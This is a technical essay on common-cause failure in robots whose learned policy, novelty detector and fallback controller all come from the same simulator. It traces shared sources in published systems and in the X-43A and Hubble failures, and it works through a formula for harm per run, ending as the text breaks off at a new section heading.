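# Common-mode failure when a robot's policy, novelty detector and fallback come from one simulator

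## How one simulator comes to supply the policy, the detector and the fallback

Common-mode failure is the failure of several components together from one shared cause. A backup helps little if whatever stops the main system also stops the backup. A robot's *policy* is a learned controller that turns sensor readings into actions. Developers often train it in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings move. Because a policy can go wrong in conditions its developers did not prepare it for, some teams add a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when conditions differ from those the policy suits, and a *fallback*, which takes over after the alarm. The fallback might be a second learned policy, a controlled stop or a brake. If the detector and the fallback were developed in the same simulator as the policy, one error in that simulator can undermine all three,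 and this shared weakness is easy to miss.

### Training a policy in simulation

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The policy, a neural network, issues motor commands, and the simulator computes what happens. A reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated copies of the company's humanoid robot walking in parallel over varied terrain, with trips, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing give the network years of simulated walking, and the company then loads it onto real robots with no further training. Figure's later *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller trained across more than 200,000 parallel environments. That controller also learned from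 over 1,000 hours of human motion recordings, but these only supplied a style of movement to copy. Its training took place entirely in simulation, so it learned about the robot's own weight, motors and footing from the simulator.

No simulator matches the real machine exactly. Figure cautions that a simulator-trained policy is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". The standard remedy is *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training so that the trained policy tolerates a range of conditions. *Training a humanoid robot for hard work* (Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi) describes how Boston Dynamics taught its Atlas humanoid to lift a mini-fridge over millions of simulated hours, while slightly varying the weight of the fridge, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. The training loads ranged from 50 to 70 pounds, and the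 real robot later carried more than 100. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) lists more parameters for a soft-bodied quadruped with suction feet: link masses, joint stiffness and damping, actuator lag, and the force of the suction cups.

In symbols, a simulator computes the next state from the present state and action, $x_{t+1} = f_\xi(x_t, a_t)$, where $\xi$ is the list of parameters. Domain randomization looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best average reward $J$ over parameters drawn from some distribution $p$:

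$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[ J(\pi, f_\xi) \right]$$

The right choice of $p$ isn't obvious. argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on simulation-based control, asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be. It also raises two older concerns from control theory. A policy can fit quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the real world, and a designer who varies each error independently can conclude that a system is stable when some combination of errors would make it unstable.

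### Wrong parameters and missing physics

Write $f^*$ for how the real robot and its surroundings behave. If some setting of $\xi$ makes $f_\xi$ match $f^*$, the simulator's only possible error is a *wrong parameter*. Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real floor, which is wet, has 0.4. Training over the range 0.3 to 1.0 would include the real value. Policies sometimes work outside the training range too, as the overloaded fridge suggests. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020), a four-legged robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg payload, which was 22.7% of its weight and was never part of the simulation.

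A simulator has *missing physics* when no setting of its parameters $\xi$ reproduces a real effect. For example, a hypothetical four-legged inspection robot might be trained on slopes, steps and rubble, all as hard as concrete, with friction and payload randomized over wide ranges. Its route then crosses thick foam matting. A foot stops at the surface of rigid ground, but it sinks into foam, which pushes back harder with depth and returns some of the energy late or never. Randomizing the existing parameters more widely would not help, because none of them makes a simulated foot sink.

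Whether foam counts as missing physics therefore depends on the simulator. In simulators that treat the ground as a spring with a damper, an unexpectedly soft floor is closer to a wrong parameter. *MILD* (2026) goes further, training a two-legged walker with a contact solver that represents deformable ground, and the resulting controllers adapted to real surfaces across a wide range of stiffness. A team that has thought of foam can add it to the simulator. The foam in the example stands in for a harder problem, an effect that nobody on the team thought of.

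Physics missing from the simulator makes the training wrong about something, but it doesn't necessarily make the robot fall. A policy that has practised with random shoves and badly placed steps has met disturbances somewhat like the ones a soft floor causes, even if it has never met a soft floor.

### The detector, the fallback and the reasons for sharing

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a current example of the full arrangement on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Agile But Safe, a four-legged system, has the same three parts. The G1 walks under one policy and has a second, a balancing policy, as its fallback. A learned score, called the *safety value function*, estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure from its present state. Failure means that the balancing policy does not bring the robot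 back to a steady upright stance within three seconds. A second network learns to copy the score on the training data, and the monitor treats a state as unfamiliar when the two networks diverge. The balancing policy takes over when the score is bad or the divergence is large.

Feng and colleagues tested the three parts together in simulation. With shoves lasting up to 0.3 seconds, the monitor and fallback cut the share of runs that ended in a fall from 12.2% to 8.9%. With a deliberately degraded walking policy and no shoves, the share dropped from 35% to 10.6%. They expect lower failure rates on the real robot, assuming its dynamics lie well within the range of the randomization. That assumption addresses wrong parameters but not missing physics. They demonstrated the system on hardware only qualitatively and gave no failure rates.

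Detectors and fallbacks work together on real robots. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor for manipulation tasks, paired with predefined recovery moves. In 40 real trials of a packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and recovery succeeded in 13 of those 15. The other five failures got through, three because the monitor missed them and two because recovery did not work.

A careful team might build the policy, detector and fallback in one simulator partly because failures there damage no hardware. A detector needs examples of failure, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on failure detection, points out that guarantees for a detector would require data from both successful and unsuccessful runs. Every unsuccessful run on hardware may break the robot, but in a simulator a team can collect thousands of falls overnight.

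The simulator also provides exact labels. Lee and colleagues trained their walking policy using a "teacher" network that had the true terrain shape and contact forces, which the simulator already holds but cameras and laser scanners cannot reliably measure outdoors. Feng and colleagues ran the balancing policy 100 times from each test state and averaged the outcomes, which is hardly possible with a physical robot in mid-stumble. However, these labels are exact only for the simulated world, so a state labeled "recoverable" is one from which the robot recovers on the simulated floor.

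Training in simulation also saves hardware time. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a robot that learned directly on hardware needed about 5.5 hours to learn to walk forward and backward on one mattress. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes a first stage of training for a four-legged robot, on flat simulated ground, that took under five minutes on two graphics cards. The tasks differ, so the ratio means little, but simulation is clearly faster. The same framework also produced a fall-recovery policy for the same robot, and both policies transferred to the real machine without further tuning. A team with a working simulator can get a learned fallback mostly by writing another reward function.

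A less obvious reason for using one simulator is that the detector is often defined in terms of the fallback. The score that Feng and colleagues use indicates whether their particular balancing policy can still save the robot, and the only way to find out is to run that policy from a great many precarious states. The team will therefore train the detector wherever it can most easily run those trials.

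### The argument, step by step

The worry about sharing a simulator can be set out like this:

1. The simulator leaves out some real effect, and the robot meets that effect at work.
2. The policy learned in the simulator, and under this effect it fails.
3. The detector learned what is normal and what is dangerous from the same simulator, so it gives no alarm, or gives one too late.
4. The fallback learned to recover in the same simulator, so even a timely alarm hands the robot to a controller that cannot save it.
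5. The failures of the three components may therefore coincide, and more often than their separate failure rates would suggest.

Steps 1 and 2 are both necessary, because this cause leads to harm only if the robot meets the missing effect and the policy fails to cope with it. Harm then needs only one of steps 3 and 4. If the detector misses the effect, the fallback is never activated, however good it is. If the fallback cannot cope, even a perfect detector does not prevent harm. Anyone defending a design therefore has to show that neither step 3 nor step 4 applies to it.

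Both of those steps depend on the design as well as on the shared simulator. A detector that continually compares the motion a model predicts with the motion the sensors measure may raise an alarm *because* the simulator is wrong, since it measures that error. A fallback that slowly folds the legs and sets the robot down relies on very little physics, so there is little for the simulator to get wrong. This is why the conclusion in step 5 uses "may". How much more often the failures coincide varies from one robot to another.

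Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, defines the term as two or more components failing in the same manner because of a single event or cause. The ISO wording in IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* requires only that different items fail in the same way, possibly from different causes. The foam case fits neither definition well, because the policy stumbles, the detector raises no alarm and the fallback slips. These are different failures with a shared cause, so the stricter term is common-cause failure. The distinction doesn't affect the argument, and "common-mode failure" can cover both.

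The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants and miscalibration among the typical shared causes of failure, and warns that a classical reliability model that omits them may dangerously underestimate risk. Miscalibration is the closest of these to a faulty simulator. If a workshop calibrates three instruments against the same bad gauge, their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right.

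The traditional defence is *diverse redundancy*, which means backing up a component with one built differently, so that a single cause is less likely to make both fail. For a robot, the components have to differ in whatever could cause the shared failure. Two simulators from different vendors don't protect a robot on foam if both model floors as rigid. But a detector and a policy can share a simulator and still differ in the relevant way if the detector's model of normal motion comes from recordings of the real robot.

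### The robot on the foam

The inspection robot's supporting feet sink, so its body rides lower than it did when the policy was trained, and a swinging foot that would have cleared a hard floor can catch. In the mattress experiment, foam only 4 cm thick required substantially higher foot clearance, and a policy trained only on flat ground could not walk on it. That robot had learned on a real floor, so it failed because its training was narrow, not because of a simulator.

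There is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can handle ground it never trained on. Lee and colleagues trained only on rigid simulated terrain, and their robot walked through mud, moss and snow. It never failed in the forest tests, while an older controller failed frequently. It crossed moss at 0.45 metres per second, against 0.20 for the older controller when that one could walk at all. The policy used a history of joint and motion readings, which let it react to a slipping or trapped foot, and the simulated terrain became more difficult as it improved. Three years later, Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain*, which shares an author with the first paper, that policies from simulation were still not applicable on soft ground, especially at high speed. They added deforming ground to the training, and their robot ran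 along a beach at about 3 metres per second with its feet submerged in sand, as Popular Science reported in *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn’t just for ‘Baywatch’*. Speed probably explains a good part of the disagreement. The inspection robot has a fair chance of crossing the foam at a slow walk without its backups, but its chances look much worse at a run.

Suppose the robot does begin to fall, and its detector is a safety value function like the one on the G1. The function's inputs are torso height, tilt, speed and joint positions, none of which measures the ground. A moderate sideways lean is common in the training data, and the fallback nearly always recovered from it on the simulated floor. The safety score therefore comes out safe and the measure of unfamiliarity stays low, although the same lean has different consequences on foam. The detector might still detect the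 danger if the sunken feet produce a combination of readings that hard ground never does, such as a torso too close to the surface for the angle of the legs. But if the robot infers its height from its joints and motion sensors, as the G1 does, that mismatch may not appear in the detector's inputs. A detector that compares predictions with measurements would have more evidence, since a rigid-floor prediction is wrong at every footfall, but it might also raise an alarm on foam that the policy could have crossed.

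If the alarm does come in time, a learned recovery policy would probably step out to catch the lean and push off hard. The foot would then sink into the foam, the push would come late and weak, and the robot would fall, unless the policy turned out to be as tolerant as the walker of Lee and colleagues. Reasoning alone can't settle which would happen. A plain controlled crouch is more likely to work, provided the robot is not already moving fast, because the legs only have to fold as gravity lowers the body, and the foam softens the landing.

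## Tracing what each component took from the simulator

A simulator has many parts, and a detector can share some of them with the policy but not others. For the robot on the foam, it matters a great deal whether the components share a model of the ground, but a shared, slightly wrong figure for the robot's weight makes little difference. Knowing only that three components share a simulator is therefore not enough to act on. Anyone designing or judging such a system needs a list showing, for each part, where each component got its information: the simulator, a hardware recording, an equation, a sensor or a mechanism.

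### How to make the trace

The trace is a table. Each component gets a column, including parts that are easy to forget, such as a network that turns camera images into distances. Each kind of source gets a row, and eight rows cover most systems:

- the equations of motion and the contact model, which determine how forces move the robot and what happens when a foot or gripper touches something
- the robot description file, with its masses, lengths, joint limits and shapes
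- the actuator and sensor-noise models, meaning how simulated motors respond to commands and how far simulated readings stray from the truth
- the randomization ranges
- the failure labels, or the rule by which a simulated run counts as a failure
- the alarm thresholds, and the data on which the team set them
- the training data, including data that one component generated for another
- the team's own assumptions, such as "the floor is hard" or "obstacles stand still"

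The work then goes like this:

1. In each cell, write something specific: a file and its version, a numerical range, a dataset. "Simulation" is not an entry.
2. Follow each entry back to where it started. A threshold that someone chose by looking at simulated runs came from the simulator, even if that person typed it in by hand. A motor model fitted to bench measurements came from hardware, but if every component uses that model, they still share it.
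3. Add a row for what each component reads while the robot is running. If the detector's output steers the fallback, an error in the detector reaches the fallback whatever data each of them trained on.
4. Mark every row where the policy shares an entry with the detector or with the fallback. Either is enough for concern.
5. For each marked row, suppose that the entry is wrong and write down what each component would do. Where the error could be missing physics, and not just a wrong parameter, the row needs an independent source or a hardware test.
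6. Add a last column for the tests of the whole system. A team that tests only in the simulator it trained in will not find what that simulator leaves out.

The assumptions row is the hardest to fill, because people rarely write down assumptions they don't know they are making. Someone from outside the team has a better chance of spotting them.

### Agile But Safe

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that suits a first trace, because the paper reports nearly everything the table needs. The system let a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Most earlier walking robots that avoided obstacles stayed below 1 metre per second.

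The system has four neural networks. An *agile policy* makes the robot run towards a goal position. A *recovery policy*, the fallback, makes it follow a commanded velocity as quickly as it can. A *reach-avoid value network*, a kind of safety value function, serves as the detector, but it estimates danger and has no separate measure of unfamiliarity. A *ray-prediction network* turns depth-camera images into the distances to obstacles along 11 horizontal rays in front of the robot.

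"Reach-avoid" means reaching a target while avoiding failure. The value $V$ of a state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\zeta(s),\ \min\left\{l(s),\ V\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big)\right\}\right\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agile policy and $f$ gives the state that follows $s$. The function $\zeta$ is positive when the robot is in a failure state, such as a collision, and $l$ is zero or negative when the robot is at its goal. The minimum is zero or negative if the robot is already at its goal or its next state has a value of zero or less. The maximum makes the value positive if the present state is a failure, whatever the minimum is. So $V(s) \le 0$ exactly when the agile policy, starting from $s$, will reach the goal without a failure on the way. He and colleagues trained the network on a very slightly discounted version of this equation, because repeated updates with the undiscounted version are not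 guaranteed to converge.

In the training data, $f$ is the simulator, so even a perfectly trained network would carry the simulator's errors.

On the robot, the agile policy keeps control while the network's estimate $\hat V$ is below −0.05. At or above that threshold, the recovery policy takes over, and the value network acquires a second job, which is to help choose the velocity that the recovery policy should follow. A short search looks for the command $c$ (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) that solves

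$$\min_c\ d(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat V(c, G, R) < -0.05$$

where $d(c)$ is the distance left to the goal after 0.05 seconds at that velocity, $G$ is the goal's position and $R$ is the list of ray distances. The search starts from the robot's present velocity and finishes within five steps of gradient descent. In effect it finds a way of moving from which the agile policy could safely carry on, and once the robot moves that way, control returns to the agile policy.

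The trace for these four components looks like this.

| Source | Agile policy | Value network (detector) | Recovery policy (fallback) | Ray-prediction network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and contact model | Isaac Gym simulator | The same, through runs of the agile policy | Isaac Gym | The same, through runs of the agile policy |
| Robot description | Simulated Go1 | The same, through those runs | Simulated Go1 | The same, through those runs |
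| Actuator and noise models | Random torque errors; noise on joint, rotation and distance readings | No separate model | Same as the agile policy | Blur, noise and erased patches in the images |
| Randomization ranges | Friction 0.4 to 1.1; body mass ±1.5 kg; ground height differences up to 7 cm | Obstacles at the hardest training level | Same friction and mass; wider range of starting speeds and tilts | Obstacles of varied shapes |
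| Failure labels | Penalty for unwanted collisions | The same collisions, with the steps just before them also marked | Same penalty, but knees may touch the ground | None |
| Alarm threshold | None | −0.05, compared with others in simulation | Same threshold, in the search for commands | None |
| Training data | Simulated trial and error | 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy | Simulated trial and error | About 250,000 simulated images; starting weights from earlier image training |
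| Assumptions | The robot never has all feet off the ground | Obstacles stand still | The robot soon reaches the commanded velocity | Simulated depth images resemble real ones |
| Live inputs | Ray distances, goal, joint and motion sensors | Ray distances, goal, velocity | Commands chosen with the value network; joint and motion sensors | Depth camera |

Nearly every path leads back to Isaac Gym. The small exceptions are the image network's starting weights and the speed and torque limits taken from the robot's hardware specifications. The first row is the main concern because the listed randomization varies the ground's height and friction but does not soften it, so the policy, detector and fallback all lack the physics of a floor that gives way.

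Suppose a real floor lengthens the robot's braking distance in a way the simulator does not represent. The value network learned from runs in which the agile policy could stop and turn sharply, so its estimate stays below the threshold too long and the switch comes late. The search then picks a velocity that would have been safe on the simulated floor. The recovery policy, which learned to brake on the simulated floor, takes longer than expected to slow down even to that velocity. All three errors make a collision more likely.

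The threshold has a similar problem. He and colleagues chose −0.05 to allow for *learning errors*, the gap between the network's estimate and the true value. That true value comes from the simulator, so the allowance covers errors in copying the simulator but not errors in the simulator itself. They tried thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1 and found little change in performance, but they ran that comparison in simulation too, where the copying error was the only one present. The failure labels mattered far more. Marking the ten time steps before each collision as increasingly bad, instead of marking only the collision, reduced the complete system's collision rate from 14.7% to 5.7%.

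### What the trials of Agile But Safe showed

He and colleagues tested in simulation with eight obstacles in a space of 5.5 by 4 metres. Over 10,000 random runs for each of three trained versions, the agile policy alone collided in 21.7% of runs and the full system in 5.7%. The success rate rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%, because the full system ran out of time in 15.2% of runs, against 1.0% for the policy alone. That is a reasonable trade if collisions are worse than timeouts. But by the sixth step of the procedure, these runs provide no evidence about errors in the simulator, because the same simulator determined the results.

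Only the hardware trials could reveal errors that the components shared because of the simulator. The robot ran ten times in each of three places: a dim, narrow corridor, a furnished hall and an open playground. The full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of the 10 runs in each place. The agile policy alone was faster but collided more often. This is good evidence in favor of a shared simulator, since a detector and a fallback that had learned their physics only in simulation made a real robot safer.

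Further demonstrations went well outside the training ranges. The robot ran on icy snow, carried a 12 kg payload equal to its own weight (training had varied its mass by only 1.5 kg), and withstood a kick and a blow from a ball. It also dodged moving people, although the value network had learned only from stationary obstacles. The random torques in training probably explain some of this tolerance. Without them, He and colleagues found, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running, because real motors behave differently from simulated ones. They had no exact motor model, so they used the random torques to compensate. A team can compensate for some missing physics this way once hardware has exposed its effects.

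He and colleagues attribute the one collision in the corridor to objects that the ray-prediction network failed to detect in the dim light. As the table shows, the agile policy and the value network that serves as the detector both take that network's output as a live input, so neither can respond to an obstacle missing from the rays. The search for a recovery command uses the same rays. On this reading, the published trials contain a real *joint failure*, an event in which the policy fails and the detector and fallback together do not prevent the harm. The cause was shared perception, not contact physics, so a trace restricted to the simulator's equations would have missed it.

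The trials do not settle the more worrying case. Nine successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The counted runs took place on floors and a playground, while snow and grass appeared only in demonstrations. The reported successes, collisions and speeds describe the whole system, so readers cannot work out how often the value network switched too late or the recovery policy failed after a timely switch. He and colleagues also did not set out to find a surface that defeats the policy and then check whether the other two components coped, which would directly test the effect of a shared contact model.

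The 2026 humanoid system of Feng and colleagues keeps the layout of this 2024 work. A 2026 system for robot arms also uses the reach-avoid score, but the sources there are quite different.

### A policy from demonstrations and a monitor from photographs

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) starts from an imitation policy, which learns by copying a person. Someone guided a Franka arm by hand through 45 demonstrations for each of two tasks, picking a sweet out of clutter and moving an object into a bowl. The policy therefore learned from the real arm how the arm and the objects move.

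Ahmed and Begum, by contrast, trained the monitor in a digital copy of the scene, or *digital twin*. They built it from 100 photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. This took about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task, with noise added and with objects shifted by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the runs failed. They used these runs to train a function $Q(s,a)$, which is negative when the action $a$ in state $s$ is likely to end in failure.

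The function $Q$ combines three scores for the object the arm should pick up: whether the camera can see it, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. When $Q$ is negative, the recovery mechanism adjusts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and halts if $Q$ is still negative.

| Source | Policy | Monitor | Recovery |
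|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Real arm, through demonstrations | Twin with the arm's geometry, but no contact or friction | Direction of increasing $Q$ |
| Image encoder | Its own | The policy's encoder, for the familiarity score | The same, through $Q$ |
| Demonstrations | 45 per task | The same ones, as the standard of what looks familiar | The same, through $Q$ |
| Failure labels | None | Runs of the policy in the twin | The same, through $Q$ |
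| Live inputs | Images drawn from the twin, plus joint readings | The same twin and wrist camera | The monitor's output |

The policy and the monitor are independent if judged by the first row alone, since the policy learned from a real arm and the monitor from a reconstruction. But the twin reproduces only appearance. Without information about friction, the monitor cannot share the policy's mistakes about it, but it cannot catch them either. Ahmed and Begum report that the twin had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures, and they expect the monitor to be somewhat optimistic near contact. The difference in sources therefore gives little protection when the object is slippery.

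The remaining rows show that the components share more than "learned in a different simulator" would suggest. The familiarity score uses the policy's own image encoder, which condenses a picture into 128 numbers. If the encoder gives a strange scene nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, the policy acts as though the scene were normal and the score marks it as familiar. During operation, the system also redraws the twin ten times a second from the wrist camera, and both the policy and the monitor work from the redrawn scene. If the object-tracking software puts an object in the wrong place, both receive the same wrong picture.

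Ahmed and Begum also measured the effect of shared training data directly. They trained five copies of the policy from different random starting points and used the spread of their actions as an alarm. The alarm scored only 0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action when the policy failed.

On the real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs, and with the monitor and recovery it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. However, 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number, so at least one of the reported figures is approximate, and Ahmed and Begum do not say which runs produced the grasp failures that the twin missed. The real disturbances also stayed within the 5 cm and 30 degrees that the monitor had trained on, and they found its predictions unreliable beyond that range. When they compared their monitor with others, they judged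 each recovery by whether it raised their own $Q$ function above zero, a test their method could hardly fail. The real runs are better evidence because they do not have that weakness.

### The X-43A: two analyses from one set of models

Aerospace engineers met the same difficulty with the X-43A, a 12-foot unpiloted research aircraft that NASA built to test engines at more than five times the speed of sound. A modified Pegasus rocket was meant to carry it to the right speed and altitude. On 2 June 2001, a B-52 released the rocket and aircraft, still joined, over the Pacific. About 11.5 seconds later they began to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, further each time. The rudder's motor stalled about 13 seconds after release, a fin broke off at 13.5 seconds, and range safety staff destroyed the vehicle at 48.6 seconds.

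According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the vehicle's control system was deficient for the flight because inaccurate models had overestimated its margins. The engineers had used a linear model to calculate stability margins and a nonlinear simulation to compute the whole motion, and both predicted a stable flight. But they had built both from the same supporting models, and those of the fin actuators, aerodynamics and mass distribution were wrong.

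The size of the error is clear from the *gain margin*, which measures how much more strongly a controller could react before its corrections begin to feed an oscillation. The requirement was 6 decibels, a factor of about 2. Before the flight, the engineers had calculated 8 decibels for roll, a factor of about 2.5, but corrected models gave less than 2 decibels, a factor of less than 1.3.

A trace would have listed the same fin, aerodynamic and mass models under the autopilot design, the margin calculation and the flight simulation. The team could have seen from that table that the agreement between its two analyses was a single piece of evidence and that the three shared models needed an outside check, though not how large the errors were. The investigators later made such checks, with mechanical tests of the fin actuators and wind-tunnel tests of a small-scale model.

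The row for assumptions would have raised a second question, because much of the modelling came from earlier Pegasus flights, which had mostly succeeded but in much thinner air. Near the speed of sound, the X-43A's rocket met a dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) of 650 pounds per square foot, against about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. There had been a warning in 1999, when a Pegasus carrying the WIRE satellite swung badly in roll and yaw at similar speeds before recovering. The engineers then changed the autopilot and improved the aerodynamic and actuator models, and later Pegasus flights went well, but again in thin air.

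The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board also found that the engineers had varied the models' parameters too little, equivalent to using too narrow a randomization range. When the investigators corrected only the models' central values, the simulated vehicle still flew stably. The simulation reproduced the loss of control only after they combined all the corrections with realistic uncertainty. NASA (2003) withheld two of the report's eleven chapters, in part under export-control rules, so some details are not public.

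One protection, the command that destroyed the vehicle, did work. It did not depend on accurate models of roll or fin movement, and the vehicle stayed within the test range.

### The Hubble mirror: one template for making and checking

The testing of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror is a clear case of a check that shared its source with the thing it checked. NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and soon found that it could not focus properly. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape.

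Opticians cannot easily test a mirror of this shape directly, so they use a *null corrector*, an optical template through which a mirror of the right shape looks like a simple sphere. Perkin-Elmer designed a very accurate one from two small mirrors and a lens. Technicians set the lens about 1.3 mm out of place, although the design allowed an error of only a hundredth of a millimetre. They were measuring with a beam of light meant to reflect off the end of a metal rod. The light most likely bounced off a cap on the rod instead, where the cap's dull coating had chipped away.

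Perkin-Elmer used this one device both to guide the polishing and to verify the finished mirror. Measured with it, the mirror matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, but the real error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance. A trace with columns for polishing and verification would have listed the device in both. The team could have drawn it up before polishing began, because the written plan, which NASA had accepted, was to rely entirely on that device.

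Other instruments did show the error. A device that imitated a perfect mirror, which the technicians used to align the apparatus, gave a distorted pattern each time. So did an older type of null corrector made only of lenses, when they measured the curvature of the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the instruments both times because they considered the main device more precise. It was designed to be, but the lens-only corrector was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the imitation mirror to 0.14, so either could easily reveal an error of 0.4.

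A trace would have shown the opticians that their one favourable result came from the template itself, while both unfavourable results came from instruments with their own references. They should then have trusted the unfavourable results more. The corresponding mistake for a robot would be to dismiss a rough hardware measurement because the simulator computes to more decimal places.

A table might still not have been enough, because it helps only if somebody with the authority to stop the work reads it. Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers, with the agreement of NASA's project office, had excluded quality-assurance staff from key areas at critical times, and the project was over budget, late and under threat of cancellation.

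NASA had also paid for a backup mirror from Eastman Kodak, which used entirely different methods to make and test it. NASA's investigators had every reason to believe that this mirror was the right shape. It provided fully diverse redundancy, but it stayed on the ground because NASA had to choose one mirror for the telescope and chose Perkin-Elmer's. Testing the chosen mirror with Kodak's instruments should have exposed the error before launch.

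## Estimating the combined failure rate when errors are shared

A trace shows which entries the policy shares with its backups, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Calculating the rate takes a short formula and some care over which failures to count, because two of the formula's three quantities depend on why the policy failed. A team that measures those two in its own simulator measures them only for the failures that simulator can produce.

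### Harm per run

Call one task from start to finish a *run*, for example one trip along an inspection route. Three probabilities matter:

- $f$: the policy fails during a run, meaning that the run would end in harm if the robot had no backup
- $m$: the detector misses that failure, because it gives no alarm or because the alarm comes too late to be of use
- $r$: the fallback does not prevent the harm after a timely alarm

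Harm can come about in two ways. Either the policy fails and the detector misses it, which has probability $f \times m$, or the policy fails, the alarm comes in time and the fallback fails anyway, which has probability $f \times (1-m) \times r$. The two can't happen in the same failure, so their probabilities add:

$$h = f\,[\,m + (1-m)\,r\,]$$

The bracketed term, $b$, is the share of policy failures that become joint failures. We can check the formula against the packing trials in RoboMonitor. Their counts give $f = 18/40$, $m = 3/18$ and $r = 2/15$, so $b$ is about 0.28 and $h$ is 0.125, or 5 joint failures in 40 runs.

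Both $m$ and $r$ are conditional on the policy failing, which is easy to forget. A detector that flags 99% of the strange conditions in a test set can have an $m$ much higher than 0.01, because the policy may cope with nearly all of those conditions, and the ones that make it fail may be among the 1% that the detector misses. The value of $r$ is also conditional on the alarm having come, and the fallback has to start from whatever posture the failing policy left the robot in. A fallback that recovers 98% of the time from postures sampled in a simulator may do much worse from the postures that a soft floor produces. Measuring either number properly requires trials in which the policy fails.

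The fall rates in Feng and colleagues' humanoid experiments give a $b$ of about 0.73 when the cause was a shove and 0.30 when it was a degraded walking policy, with the same detector, fallback and simulator. These values are rough because a needless switch to the fallback can itself cause a fall. So a team can't quote one $b$ for a pair of backups without saying what sort of failure it applies to.

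The formula also leaves out harm from false alarms. If stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a humanoid halfway up a staircase, the team should add $(1-f)\,a\,g$, where $a$ is the chance of an alarm in a run that the policy would have completed safely and $g$ is the chance that the needless switch to the fallback does harm.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A policy fails in 1 run in 100, so $f = 0.01$. Some of its failures are *ordinary*, meaning that the simulator can reproduce them. These include failures caused by a shove, an awkward step, or floor friction within the randomized range. The backups work well on ordinary failures, with $m = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$, so $b = 0.145$. If every failure were ordinary, about 1 run in 690 (0.00145) would end in harm.

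The other failures come from missing physics, which both backups handle badly because they were trained in the same simulator. Here $m = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$, so $b = 0.94$.

Say that missing physics causes 90% of the policy's failures in real use. That may look like a stacked deck, but training in a simulator removes the failures that the simulator can show, and what remains will lean towards the ones it can't. Then

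$$h = 0.01 \times (0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.145) \approx 0.0086$$

which is 1 run in about 116, six times the figure for ordinary failures alone. A team that tested the whole system only in its simulator would be further off. It would never see the missing-physics failures, so it would measure $f$ as roughly 0.001 and harm as roughly 0.00015, about one sixtieth of the real rate.

Suppose the team now replaces the detector, the fallback or both with components that were trained on an independent source and perform better when the simulator is missing some physics.

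| Design | $m$, missing physics | $r$, missing physics | Missing-physics failures stopped | Harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from one simulator | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6% | 0.0086 |
| Independent detector | 0.2 | 0.7 | 24% | 0.0070 |
| Independent fallback | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.0077 |
| Independent detector and fallback | 0.2 | 0.2 | 64% | 0.0034 |

A much better detector cuts the harm by only about a fifth, and a much better fallback by about a tenth. The fourth column shows why. To stop a failure, the alarm must come *and* the fallback must work, so the chance of stopping it is $(1-m)(1-r)$, and the gain from improving one factor is multiplied by the other. The old fallback fails after seven of every ten alarms that the better detector adds. Even a perfect detector would leave the harm at 0.0064, and a perfect fallback would leave it at 0.0073. The second replacement reduces the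 harm more than the first. A new fallback reduces it by 0.0009 with the old detector and by 0.0036 with the new one.

The detector and the fallback need not be independent of each other. When the policy fails, a failure of either one is enough for harm, so it is slightly better if they fail on the same occasions than on different ones. In the example, the combined failure rate is 0.0086, and it would be 0.0090 if the two backups had the same average reliabilities but failed independently. Errors that a backup shares with the policy do more harm. A team with one good source of data independent of the simulator, such as a set of hardware recordings, can reasonably use it for both backups.

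### Why failures bunch together

The example assumed that the backups do badly in the same situations as the policy. A theory developed for software explains why this should be common.

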